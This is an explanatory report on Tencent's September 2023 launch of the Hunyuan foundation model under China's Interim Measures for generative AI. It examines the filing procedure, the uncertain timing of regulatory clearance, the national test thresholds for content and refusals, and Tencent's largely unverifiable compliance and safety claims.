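# Tencent's Hunyuan launch and China's generative AI filing, September 2023

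## What China's generative AI rules required in 2023

On 7 September 2023 the Chinese internet company Tencent presented Hunyuan, its family of foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks), and opened it to Chinese businesses through Tencent Cloud. China's first regulation specific to generative AI had taken effect three weeks earlier. Press accounts disagree on the dates, though they often say the government cleared Hunyuan before Tencent launched it. A launch aimed at businesses may not have needed clearance.

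### The Interim Measures and their draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other central bodies, including the ministries responsible for public security, industry, science and education. The 24 articles are dated 10 July 2023 and have applied since 15 August. They rely on two earlier sets of rules for many of their mechanisms: provisions on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, which created a public register of algorithms, and provisions on "deep synthesis" from January 2023, which dealt mainly with deepfakes. The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* treats the three as a trilogy.

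The CAC had published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), by the law firm Han Kun, compares it with the final text issued three months later. Under the draft, every company had to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a generative AI product to the public. The July text keeps the assessment only for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and adds a paragraph exempting organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The drafters also dropped a duty to collect users' real identities, a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) read the changes as greater tolerance for a technology that was still immature. For instance, providers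 had to guarantee the accuracy of their training data under the draft, but only have to take effective measures to improve it under the final version.

Although the penalties were lighter, Article 21 still requires regulators to apply the penalties in existing statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information first. Where those statutes have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning or an order to correct and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The dropped fine was at most about US$13,920, by the conversion in the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a trivial amount for a company of Tencent's size. Suspension of a flagship product, which regulators can still order, would be much more serious.

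### Duties on content and data

Article 4, the political core of the regulation, requires providers and users to uphold "socialist core values". It forbids generating content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads violence, pornography or harmful falsehoods. It also requires steps against discrimination, and respect for intellectual property, privacy and reputation. In Chinese usage, "content safety" roughly means keeping the forbidden content out of a service's output.

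Other articles set out the provider's duties. Article 7 requires training data and any underlying foundation model to come from lawful sources, and the use of personal information to have consent or another legal basis. The requirement of lawful sources remains in the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), although the Library of Congress summary reports that the draft's language on the legitimacy of data sources was removed. The final text did drop the draft's sentence making providers answerable for that legitimacy. Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a content producer, so it cannot claim to be a neutral carrier of the model's output. Under Article 14, a provider that finds unlawful output must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report the matter to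 the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report that too.

These duties apply to every service covered by the Measures for as long as the service runs. Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment under the relevant state rules and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions.

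The Measures do not define that phrase. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, published a week after the Measures took effect, Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) borrow a definition from a 2018 regulation on security assessments. It covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to act. Based on their experience, the lawyers advise reading the definition broadly, so that a service may qualify if its direct or indirect audience is fairly open and made up of unspecified users. A general-purpose chatbot that anyone can sign up for would be hard to exclude under that reading.

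Article 17 as issued omits the draft's word "before", so it does not explicitly require companies to complete the assessment and filing before launch. The 2022 provisions give a company ten working days after a service starts to file its algorithm. Still, Luo and Dan (2023) wrote in *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg* in August 2023 that both the assessment and the filing had to come before launch.

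### Whether a sale to businesses reaches "the public"

Article 2 is the most relevant article here because Tencent first offered Hunyuan to companies. It applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Its last paragraph exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or apply the technology but have not offered such a service to the public. A firm can therefore train a model, test it in-house and let its staff write memos with it without having to file with the CAC under the Measures.

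Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses the technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programmable interface (API), which lets a customer's software call the model. Cloud companies sell models to businesses this way. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures* warns that the rules may therefore reach firms that have no generative AI service of their own and only give access to one through an API.

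In the Chinese text, Article 2 of the Measures defines "generative AI services" as services provided "to the public". Article 22 includes services provided through an API, so how the service is delivered makes no difference, but it must still be provided to the public. The Measures do not define who counts as the public.

Some lawyers read the rules narrowly. Taylor Wessing (2023) thought that on a first reading they targeted technology companies serving individuals and had little to do with firms serving corporate customers, though it expected a broad interpretation in practice. PwC's *Embracing the new era of AI regulation* (2024) places services outside the Measures if they are "limited to certain persons or for internal use". On that reading, a model available only to corporate clients under contract appears to be exempt.

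解 and 赵 wrote that business-to-business supply is not automatically exempt from the Measures, because it depends on how the client uses the product. If the client offers it to unspecified members of the public, as with a customer-service bot, regulators are fairly likely to treat it as a public service. A product still in testing may also be covered if it has enough testers. Luo and Dan expected regulators to decide case by case. They thought that both the developer of a foundation model and the company deploying it could be providers if the public in China used the result, but noted that the Measures do not specify how the two should divide the burden. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) takes the same view of developers who supply models for others to deploy.

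The broader reading seems better when a client passes the model's output on to its own users. If an insurer buys access to a model on a cloud platform and its staff use it only to summarise internal minutes, neither company is serving the public. If the insurer uses the same model for a chat window on its website, the insurer is almost certainly serving the public, and perhaps the cloud company is too. The Measures may therefore cover some uses of an enterprise launch and not others, depending on what customers build, which the seller cannot fully know on launch day. A cautious seller had good reason to file anyway, but launching to businesses on 7 September without filing would not have been clearly unlawful, and Tencent's launch does not prove that it had filed.

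Two related rules also pushed model suppliers towards filing. The deep synthesis provisions already extended algorithm filing to "technical supporters", which 解 and 赵 interpret as including companies that supply only the underlying model. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told providers building on a third party's foundation model to use one that had been filed, in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). After that, a supplier with an unfiled model had little to offer a client with a public-facing product, even if Article 2 exempted the supplier.

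### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

The press tends to write "approval" for three different procedures.

Algorithm filing is the oldest requirement. A company enters details of itself, its algorithm and its product in a CAC online system and attaches a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety. The authorities have thirty working days to process the application, but officials often ask for more documents, and 解 and 赵 say it usually takes two to three months. The CAC publishes the results in batches, and its first list of deep synthesis algorithms, in June 2023, had 41 entries. Being on that list does not mean the CAC has cleared a chatbot for public release.

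That clearance comes from filing the generative AI service itself, which officials also call large-model filing. From here on, "filing" alone refers to this procedure. Registration is a lighter procedure for applications that serve the public by calling an already filed model, through an API or otherwise. The applicant does not have to submit a security assessment report and receives an "online number" instead of a filing number.

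The clearest account of how these fit together is a local one, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It is undated but links to a CAC notice of April 2024, so it describes the procedure after it had settled. In August 2023 things were less orderly. 解 and 赵 found no detailed rules yet for assessing generative AI, and they warned that the police and the industry ministry had security assessments of their own, which might apply on top of the CAC's. By the time of the Guangzhou guide, a filing went like this:

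1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and collects the filing form.
2. It prepares its papers, following the form and the official assessment points.
3. It runs its own security assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands the papers and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the papers and test the service. If they are not satisfied, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and submits again. If they are, they send the case up to the CAC.
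6. The CAC reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical evaluation. A pass brings a filing number, which the CAC publishes. After a fail the company has to begin the filing again.

The file includes the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules data annotators followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also supplies test accounts with and without its extra moderation layer, so reviewers can see both what a user would see and what the model produces without that layer.

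Legally, none of this is a licence. Duan and colleagues pointed out in July 2023 that Chinese law set no administrative licence specifically for generative AI services, and Article 23 of the Measures requires one only where another law already does. In practice, the filing works more like a licence than an ordinary notice to a regulator, because officials test the product, can withhold the filing number, and expect the company to wait for it before opening to the public. Journalists who wrote of the first "approved" models at the end of August 2023 therefore described the practice roughly correctly, though not the law. The company still lacks some of the protection that a formal licensing procedure might give it, since the Measures set no deadline for the security assessment and no route of appeal against a refusal.

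### The test in numbers

The criteria for the assessment were published after Hunyuan's filing. The TC260 document of February 2024, whose first draft dates from October 2023, instructed companies that file to carry out the assessment it describes and submit the report. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), succeeded it on 1 November 2025 and is meant to support filing and registration. A 2024 draft of the standard from the same two bodies already had the figures below. The figures therefore show what reviewers came to ask for, not what they asked of Tencent.

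A company with a general-purpose text chatbot first writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out 31 kinds of risk. Seventeen of these concern socialist core values and discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other fourteen, such as infringement of privacy or disclosure of trade secrets, need at least 20 each. The company can distribute the remaining questions, at least 870, as it likes. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must meet that threshold both when people check the answers and when keyword lists and classifiers do. The standard defines model-generated content as raw output, before any further processing, which may be why it allows up to one failure in ten.

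A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. If each sample has 300 questions, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

The limit of 15 refusals means a model can't stay safe simply by declining anything political. The bank of questions that a general-purpose model should answer must include at least 20 on each of thirteen topics, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". If the bank has exactly 500 questions, with 20 on the political system and 20 on history, a model that refuses all 40 would refuse 8% of the bank. It would fail the test, with about 24 refusals in a sample of 300.

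## When Hunyuan was launched and when it was approved

Hunyuan's filing date is uncertain, although its launch date is known. The CAC didn't release its list of filed services until April 2024, so reporters in 2023 had to rely on companies and unnamed sources, and their lists differed.

### From internal testing to the enterprise launch

On 4 August 2023 the news site TechNode, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reported that Tencent had begun beta testing Hunyuan. Several employees told 36Kr that they could now chat with bots, generate images from text and draft content for web pages. Testing may have started earlier, since South China Morning Post's *Tencent to launch AI foundation model for ChatGPT-like applications*, published in the week of the launch, mentions "a few months" of internal tests.

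On Tencent's earnings call of 16 August, its founder and chief executive, Pony Ma, said the company was still "refining our proprietary foundation model". On 4 September Li Qiang, the vice-president in charge of sales to governments and companies, told a conference in Chongqing that the model's formal release would come soon. The South China Morning Post noted that Tencent had not yet said whether the general public would get access.

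Tencent launched Hunyuan three days later, at its annual Global Digital Ecosystem Summit in Shenzhen. The company said in a press release that businesses in China could now access the model through APIs on Tencent Cloud, test it, build applications on it and fine-tune it (train it further for their own needs). Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice-president, said Hunyuan had over 100 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and that Tencent had trained it on more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). China Daily reported that he also told the summit Hunyuan beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at writing long Chinese texts and at some mathematics problems.

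Most outlets agreed that business access began that day. The Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use* (2023), says companies can use the model "now", and Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Business-Focused AI as Race With China Peers Heats Up* (2023) describes it as available for testing and development. The exception is TechNode's *Tencent launches Hunyuan large language model* (2023), which says direct API access was still to come. Tencent's own wording is probably the better guide to what it was offering. But a customer who got access on 7 September still had to build a product with the model, so few if any clients can have offered one to their own users that day. That matters because, on the broader reading of Article 2, a sale to a business becomes a public service when the client passes the output to the public.

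Ordinary users did not get a chatbot at the launch. Cao (2023), in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*, reported the business release under a headline that described the chatbot's public debut as still "on hold". Tencent did have a chatbot by then. uSMART's Chinese market-news item, *騰訊(00700.HK)混元大模型正式亮相 將公布大模型和AI聊天機械人*, describes one with a creative writing section where employees could generate social media posts, short-video scripts and pictures in various styles. The headline does not give a reason for the hold. Tencent may have lacked clearance or chosen to wait despite having it.

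### The approvals of 31 August

News of the first approvals broke at about 11 p.m. on 30 August, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023), a translation from 36Kr. It reports that eight organisations were approved, all from Beijing and Shanghai. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone almost immediately.

Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists eight organisations by city. The five from Beijing were Baidu, ByteDance, the start-ups Zhipu AI and Baichuan, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The three from Shanghai were SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Yicai also counted eight on 31 August, and China Daily (2023) listed the same eight on 5 September. Tencent is on none of these lists.

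Other outlets counted eleven. DIGITIMES's *China greenlights first batch of 11 LLMs* names Tencent, Huawei and Baidu among the companies approved on 31 August. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* and Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023) also give eleven, though Global Times adds "reportedly", and neither mentions Tencent.

The CAC did not help resolve this. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) relied on people familiar with the matter and company confirmations, and the regulator did not answer a faxed request for comment.

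The two counts may both be right if they measure different things. China Daily counted eight organisations that opened their models to the public on 31 August. The same article reports that iFlytek, an AI company based in Hefei, said that day that it was in the first batch to finish filing. Pandaily left iFlytek's model off its list, and Yicai reported that the company was still applying. If iFlytek's statement was accurate, the list of eight was not a full list of completed filings.

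Adding iFlytek, Tencent and Huawei to the eight gives eleven. All three have their headquarters outside Beijing and Shanghai, which could explain why they were missing. Companies file through the internet regulator's office in their own province, and Alibaba Cloud said on 31 August that it expected "relevant local departments" to release the initial list within a week. Beijing and Shanghai may just have announced their companies first. This is a reconstruction, however, and another company in Tencent's place would also bring the total to eleven.

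Later counts partly support the reconstruction. Ye reported for Reuters in *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months* that regulators had approved four batches by early 2024. Hi-Network's *China approves over 40 AI models to narrow US development gap* dates the second and third to November and December 2023, so there was no separate batch in September. TMTPOST's *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) names five companies from the second batch, including NetEase and Ant Group but not Tencent. Tencent had opened a Hunyuan service to the public before that batch became known. If every filing belonged to a batch, Tencent's was most likely in the August one.

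The condition is the weak point of this argument, because TMTPOST gives only rough numbers ("about 10" models in the first batch and "about 11" in the second), and reporters could easily have counted a company cleared on its own in mid-September in either batch.

On 1 September the CAC also published a list of 110 applications under its deepfake rules, from companies including Huawei and Alibaba. The Reuters report in Malay Mail (2023) noted that this process was separate from the one for generative AI products, so the list has no bearing on when Hunyuan was approved.

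### The announcement of 15 September

On Friday 15 September, Tencent said it would release Hunyuan to the public. Deccan Herald and Dunya News both ran Reuters' report of the statement under the title *Tencent to launch AI model to public after regulatory approval* (2023), but their versions differ in meaning. Deccan Herald says Tencent will launch the model "after receiving regulatory approval in China", while Dunya News says it will launch the model "soon" and "is awaiting approval".

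The Deccan Herald sentence can mean either that Tencent had its approval and would now launch, or that it would launch once approval came. The Dunya News version allows only the second meaning. Its time stamp is also later, by a little over an hour if the two outlets used Indian and Pakistani time. Reuters may have clarified its story in between, or an editor in Pakistan may have reworded the sentence and accidentally removed the ambiguity. Since both versions come from the same Reuters report, the Dunya News version is only weak evidence that Tencent was still waiting for approval.

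Six weeks later, TechNode wrote that Tencent had received approval for a public chatbot "days after debuting Hunyuan in September". This fits the reading that Tencent had its approval by 15 September, and it places the approval after the launch. But TechNode may have taken the date from Tencent's announcement. If the CAC had cleared Hunyuan at the end of August and Tencent had waited two weeks to announce it, an outside reporter would still have thought the approval came in mid-September.

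Such a delay is plausible. Under the procedure in the Guangzhou guide, the CAC publishes a filing number only after the service has passed, so a company can complete its filing before the public knows. Tencent is based in Shenzhen and would have filed through the provincial office in Guangdong, while the companies that opened their services on 31 August were from two cities outside that province.

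Tencent's launch release of 7 September does not mention the filing, which is weak evidence against an August approval. Baidu announced its own approval within minutes or hours, and its shares rose by as much as 4.8%. If Tencent already had clearance, it would have had a good reason to tell its business customers, since some of them would want to build public products. But the release was about a service for businesses, so Tencent may have thought the filing was irrelevant.

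The Chinese text of Tencent's 15 September statement is one of two documents that could settle the matter. It should show whether the company already had approval or was still waiting for it. If Tencent had approval, the text might also give the date.

The other is the CAC's list of 2 April 2024. DataGuidance, a legal information service, says each entry gives the model's name, the filing entity, the territory and the registration number. None of these is a date, so the list would help only if the number contains one. A date in Hunyuan's number would be strong evidence of whether the filing came before or after the launch on 7 September. A reader would still need to know whether the date marked the application, the CAC's decision or the issue of the number.

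Without either document, it is unclear whether the filing or the launch came first. The CAC may have cleared Hunyuan as early as 31 August or as late as the days after 15 September. DIGITIMES is the only outlet to report directly that clearance came first, and the count of eleven makes an error in its report less likely. The reports that cover Tencent's approval separately put it after the launch.

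Some later accounts may have mistaken the order of events for cause and effect. On the day of the launch, China Daily wrote that Tencent's move "came after" Beijing had granted its first approvals, and named Baidu and SenseTime as recipients. A hurried reader could infer that Tencent had also been approved.

### Hunyuan inside products the public already used

Hunyuan could also reach the public through Tencent's other products. Tencent said at the launch that it had connected the model to 50 of its own products, including Tencent Meeting (video calls), Tencent Docs (online documents), QQ Browser and the search function in Weixin, the Chinese version of the messaging app WeChat. Many of their users are members of the public. If those users could get text from Hunyuan on 7 September, Tencent was already offering generative AI to the public while its chatbot was on hold.

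The press release describes some of these features as working. Tencent Meeting "now features" an assistant that writes minutes on request, and Tencent Docs can produce text in a standard format with one click. Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, described the integration less consistently in that week's coverage. China Daily reported him as saying that Tencent had already integrated Hunyuan into WeChat, online meetings and documents. According to PYMNTS, he told the broadcaster CNBC that the company "is integrating" it with video conferencing and social media products. In the uSMART item, he described tests in internal businesses and products, including Weixin's search.

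These statements are compatible, because "integrated" can mean anything from engineers connecting a trial version to every user having a new feature. Some uses were clearly internal. Cao reported that Hunyuan helped Tencent's programmers write code and its customer service staff answer questions, and the Interim Measures exempt a company's internal use of a model. For Meeting and Docs, the press release shows that Tencent presented the features as live, but not that anyone outside the company could use them. Dated release notes for the two apps, or screenshots from users in early September, would be much better evidence.

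Even a live feature might not have needed a filing. Article 17 covers only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and a tool that summarises a private meeting probably doesn't qualify. A writing tool in a free app is more likely to, at least on the Han Kun lawyers' broad reading. Weixin's search is more likely still. Showing that Tencent broke the rules would require evidence that such a feature was open to the public, that Article 17 covered it and that Tencent had not yet filed. Neither the public access nor the lack of a filing has been proven.

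TechNode reported that more than 180 Tencent applications were using Hunyuan by late October, including Meeting and the workplace messaging service WeCom. Seven weeks earlier, the number was 50. Clearance could have removed an obstacle to the expansion, but Tencent could also have already planned it or begun to count smaller applications.

### The public opening

On 26 October Tencent introduced a text-to-image feature for the general public, together with a new version of the model. By then, according to TechNode, it had been allowed to offer a public chatbot for over a month. The date when ordinary users could first talk to one is less clear than the date when Tencent announced the plan.

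*China's Tencent to Launch New LLM App for Public Use* (Zhang, 2024) reported in May 2024 that people could reach the chatbot, called Hunyuan Assistant, on their phones only through a website or a mini-program, a small application that runs inside WeChat. Tencent's first Hunyuan app for the public, Yuanbao, was due on 30 May, nearly nine months after the enterprise launch. The next day, Caixin's *Tencent Joins the Chatbot Race with Launch of 'Yuanbao'* (2024) treated the app as Tencent's entry into the market, although Hunyuan Assistant was already available. Even if the CAC did not clear Hunyuan until after 15 September, the wait for clearance can account for only a few weeks of those nine months.

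## What Tencent said about compliance and content safety

Tencent's launch material and the AI sections of its annual reports do not give a date for Hunyuan's filing. They do show what the company promised about compliance, but outsiders can check very little of it.

### Claims at the launch

On the earnings call of 16 August 2023, a day after the Interim Measures took effect, Tencent (2023) said it was "internally testing" its foundation model in different use cases. The Measures exempt internal use, so this testing did not require a filing.

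The English press release of 7 September is about what businesses need. In it, Dowson Tong said that Tencent had tried to balance the excitement of consumer chatbots against companies' need to work efficiently, cut costs and protect privacy and proprietary data. The point about data is a promise to customers, such as a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records and wants to know that nobody else will see them. This is separate from whether the model will produce forbidden content, which the release does not discuss.

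Tencent's *Generative AI for Business Center Stage* (2023), dated 21 September, gave much the same message. Tong now called protecting privacy and proprietary data the most important of those needs, and the company offered clients a "secure environment" for training their own versions. Tencent had announced Hunyuan's public release six days earlier, but the article still mentions neither the filing nor the content rules. The article is an English-language advertisement to businesses, so the omission reveals little about the filing's status.

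In *China’s tech giant Tencent releases a large language model Hunyuan*, Gao reported Tencent's claim that Hunyuan made up information 30% to 50% less often than "ChatGPT 3.5/4.0". Tencent also claimed that the rate at which the model refused improper questions had increased by 20%, but did not make clear what the increase was measured against.

Another version of the fabrication claim appears in Tencent Cloud Developer's *What Is Tencent’s Hunyuan LLM and How Is It Shaping AI Applications?*, a summary of a post from the company's developer account. It gives the same 30% to 50% figure but compares Hunyuan with leading open-source models. It attributes the gain to better pre-training algorithms and adds that engineers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to help the model detect trick questions. The choice of comparison matters a lot because GPT-4 was well ahead of the open-source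 models of 2023. The comparison with open-source models is more plausible, since it is the more modest claim and comes from closer to the engineers, but the summary is second-hand.

To find that Hunyuan invented facts 30% to 50% less often than a rival model, Tencent would have had to put the same questions to both and have people, or another model, mark each answer for invented facts. If the rival invented something in 20 of 100 answers, Hunyuan would have done so in 10 to 14. If the rival did so in 40, Hunyuan's total would be 20 to 28, which is far too many for a customer-service bot. The size of the test also matters, because a fall from 20 to 14 in 100 answers could easily be luck, but a fall from 200 to 140 in 1,000 probably isn't.

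Neither account gives the questions, their number or the rule for what counted as an invented fact. It is also unclear how the graders treated refusals. A model that declines half the questions will produce fewer invented facts but will also be less useful.

The refusal figure is even harder to interpret, because the 20% rise could be relative or in percentage points. If the earlier rate were 75%, a relative rise would bring it to 90%, while a rise of 20 percentage points would bring it to 95%. Only the second would meet the 95% that the later national standard requires. Tencent also gave no figure for how often Hunyuan refused harmless questions.

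### What Tencent told investors

Tencent gave a fuller account in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2023*, an annual report that Hong Kong's stock exchange requires from listed companies. In his message as chairman, Pony Ma pledged to develop and deploy AI "safely, ethically and in compliance with emerging AI regulations". He wrote that before putting resources into a project, teams must decide what Tencent can and will do, and what it can do but won't. He did not name any regulation, so the pledge could refer to the Interim Measures, foreign laws or both.

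The report's section on responsible AI describes the procedures behind the pledge. Tencent assesses AI products for security and compliance during development, controls training data, checks for discriminatory bias, and builds filters into its products to improve the output. An AI Technology Committee reviews projects across the company. Tencent also lists an internal system for evaluating and approving new products and features that generate content, which suggests that features need approval before release. Tencent gives no date for this system, but if it existed by 7 September 2023, it should have covered the Hunyuan features in Tencent Meeting and Tencent Docs. The Swiss business school IMD dates a related policy on AI data security to September 2023.

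Tencent gives too little detail about its filters, which can make a service look safe even when the underlying model is not. Officials reviewing a filing can test the model without the filters, but investors did not even learn how often the filters are triggered.

Tencent's researchers also follow new attack techniques from industry and academia, reproduce them and try them on Hunyuan, aiming to fix weaknesses before release. The company does not say how many attacks it tried or what share worked. In November 2023, it launched a security benchmark for language models with Tsinghua University and OWASP China, part of a non-profit software security network. The benchmark covers both attacks through prompts and the content of answers, but Tencent's description of it does not include a score for Hunyuan.

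A body called the Decision Committee is responsible for content across all Tencent products. Tencent says it strengthened protection in 2023 for AI and for important new products and functions, and that a separate team regularly checks the company's algorithms. It does not explain who sits on the committee or whether the committee can stop a launch. An investor could hold Tencent to having these procedures, but not to any particular result.

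### The certificate of 1 September 2023

Six days before the launch, Hunyuan received a "Trustworthy AI Assessment Certificate" from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The academy assessed modules including the basic service platform, model development and model capability. Tencent Cloud Developer said that the test covered 66 items and that Hunyuan got the highest scores in model development and model capability.

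The academy checked the product against a technical standard, a separate process from the CAC filing. The Interim Measures do not require the academy's certificate, and it cannot replace the CAC's own review. A reader who learns that Hunyuan passed a government institute's compliance assessment on 1 September could easily mistake this for government clearance before the launch.

Tencent reported a similar result for 22 December 2023, when Hunyuan became one of the first models to pass a compliance test run under the national committee for information technology standards. The 2023 report mentions both results in its section on responsible AI, but not the filing. This is odd, since the filing allowed Tencent to open its chatbot to the public. The company may have considered it routine legal work, or preferred not to explain a political review to foreign investors. There is no direct evidence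 for either explanation.

In its report for the following year, Tencent described Hunyuan as among the first foundation models to meet China's requirements for "generated and synthetic content, service management, and algorithmic recommendations". These three subjects match the deep synthesis provisions, the Interim Measures and the algorithm provisions, so the sentence almost certainly refers to the filing. It gives no date, and "among the first" would be true of a model cleared on 31 August or in mid-September.

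### Promises since 2024

On 24 January 2024 Tencent released a research report on the security and ethics of large models, subtitled "Responsible AI Leading Large-Scale Model Innovation". Two of its units, Zhuque Lab and the Tencent Research Institute, wrote it with outside partners. Tencent says the report analyses security frameworks and "value alignment", which means making a model's behaviour fit human values. The report does not bind the company to anything.

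Tencent made a more formal promise in December 2024, when it signed the AI Safety Commitment of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Signatories agree to set up security teams, assess safety, protect data and be more transparent. Tencent also reported that its security assessments that year had involved more than 1,000 employees and covered content, privacy and models. The number shows some effort, but the company did not report what the employees found.

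Tencent's next report, the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026), made more specific promises. It says technical, security, operations and legal staff now review a model together before launch, "ensuring full adherence to applicable regulatory requirements prior to release". This promise is clearer about timing than Article 17 of the Interim Measures, but it describes the company's practice in 2025 and can't show what Tencent did in September 2023.

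After launch, automated systems and human reviewers track a model's accuracy, stability and fairness, and users can report problems from inside the product. Tencent marks AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden markers, as Chinese rules now require. Its cloud business has a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors award the certificate to companies with suitable procedures, without testing whether a given model refuses the questions it should.

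Tencent has also adopted five Responsible AI Principles. Most are general, for instance that AI should serve humanity. One refers to "safety red lines" but doesn't define them, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has crossed one. An outside firm gave the 2025 report limited assurance, which is a lighter check than an audit. That check doesn't help much with the AI section, which has no error rates, refusal rates or attack results to verify.

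### Tencent's part in writing the rules

It is unclear whether Tencent commented on the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures. In its 2023 report, the company called itself a key member of TC260 (formerly the National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee), which published the technical requirements for filing in February 2024. Membership does not prove that Tencent's staff helped draft that document. Chinese national standards normally name the organisations that drafted them, so the foreword of the 2025 standard may show whether Tencent was involved.

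Tencent's role in voluntary standards is better documented. It helped draft two standards on the security testing of generative AI, which the World Digital Technology Academy, an international standards body, issued in April 2024. IMD reports that Tencent also worked on a third, on AI supply chain security, with Ant, Baidu, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The company also helped develop a local standard for value alignment in Shenzhen, its home city.

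In December 2024 Tencent was among the first to receive a qualification for AI security, trustworthiness and responsibility from the same academy and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance. Tencent had helped draft the academy's standards eight months earlier, and its cloud business is a senior member of the alliance. Regulators and standards bodies need people who know how these systems fail, many of whom work at companies like Tencent. But a company that helps write a test can also shape it, so the qualification is not very independent evidence, though it may be well deserved.

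Si Xiao, a Tencent vice-president who heads the Tencent Research Institute, gave the clearest statement of what the company wants from lawmakers in *Development trends of large models and Tencent’s independent innovation practice* (2024). He argued that China's future AI law should be a "development law" that helps companies achieve breakthroughs and bring products to market quickly. He thought existing rules on content and data were enough for safety, and that lawmakers should not add new barriers to entry. He also asked them to consult the industry thoroughly and keep the rules predictable. None of this is an objection to the filing. A large company that has already completed it may be fairly comfortable with the process and more worried about future rules.

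### What an outside test could show

A University of Hong Kong study illustrates what Tencent's claim about fabrication lacks. *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models in 2025, including Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 and Hunyuan-TurboS. Twenty were general-purpose models, 15 were reasoning models and two were integrated systems. The study separated factual errors from failures to stick to the context the user had supplied. According to the university, the factual tests used Chinese-language questions that required a model to retrieve information, recognise a false fact or notice a contradictory premise.

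Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second, followed by Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus models. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro series did best among the Chinese models, ahead of Tencent's, though well behind the leaders. Overall, the models were better at sticking to the context than at getting facts right. The researchers gave every model the same questions, so readers can compare them, and named the versions, so others can try to repeat the work.

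The 2023 figures are for the model Tencent launched that year, so tests of later Hunyuan models cannot confirm them. Tencent Cloud's documentation of October 2026 gives instructions for Hy3 and a preview of Hy4. A tester would need access to the original version and, ideally, Tencent's test questions.

The study also measured invented content, not refusals. Refusals are harder to judge because "content safety" covers both protection from harm and political restriction. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Tencent has translated it both ways, calling the same document the Management Code on Information Content Security in its 2023 report and the Management Code on Information Content Safety in its 2025 report. Either term could cover both a refusal to explain how to make a bomb and a refusal to discuss a protest.

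Tencent has a straightforward case for preventing harm, since more than a billion people use its services, many of them children. The company lists violence, terrorism, fraud, self-harm and pornography among the things it keeps off its platforms. Few critics would object to that aim, but they can object that Tencent publishes no figures on how well its AI achieves it or how much harmless material it blocks. The list also includes "misinformation", a term open to abuse because officials can apply it to true reports that embarrass them.

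The Interim Measures forbid services from encouraging opposition to the socialist system. Tencent's English list does not mention such opposition, although its reference to "illegal" content presumably covers it. Tencent's argument in these reports is that it obeys the law, not that political restrictions protect users. This argument has some force, because the law treats Tencent as the producer of whatever Hunyuan writes, and regulators can suspend the service. If Tencent refused to comply, its users in China would lose the chatbot for all other uses too.

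A critic would say that legal pressure explains the restriction but doesn't make it a safety measure. Someone who can't get an honest answer about their own government is worse off, and may not know it. Tencent also endorses the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information. The covenant permits limits that are set by law and necessary for national security or public order, so the company could defend some restrictions. It would have more trouble defending the ban on content that harms the country's image, because the covenant doesn't list that as a ground for limits.

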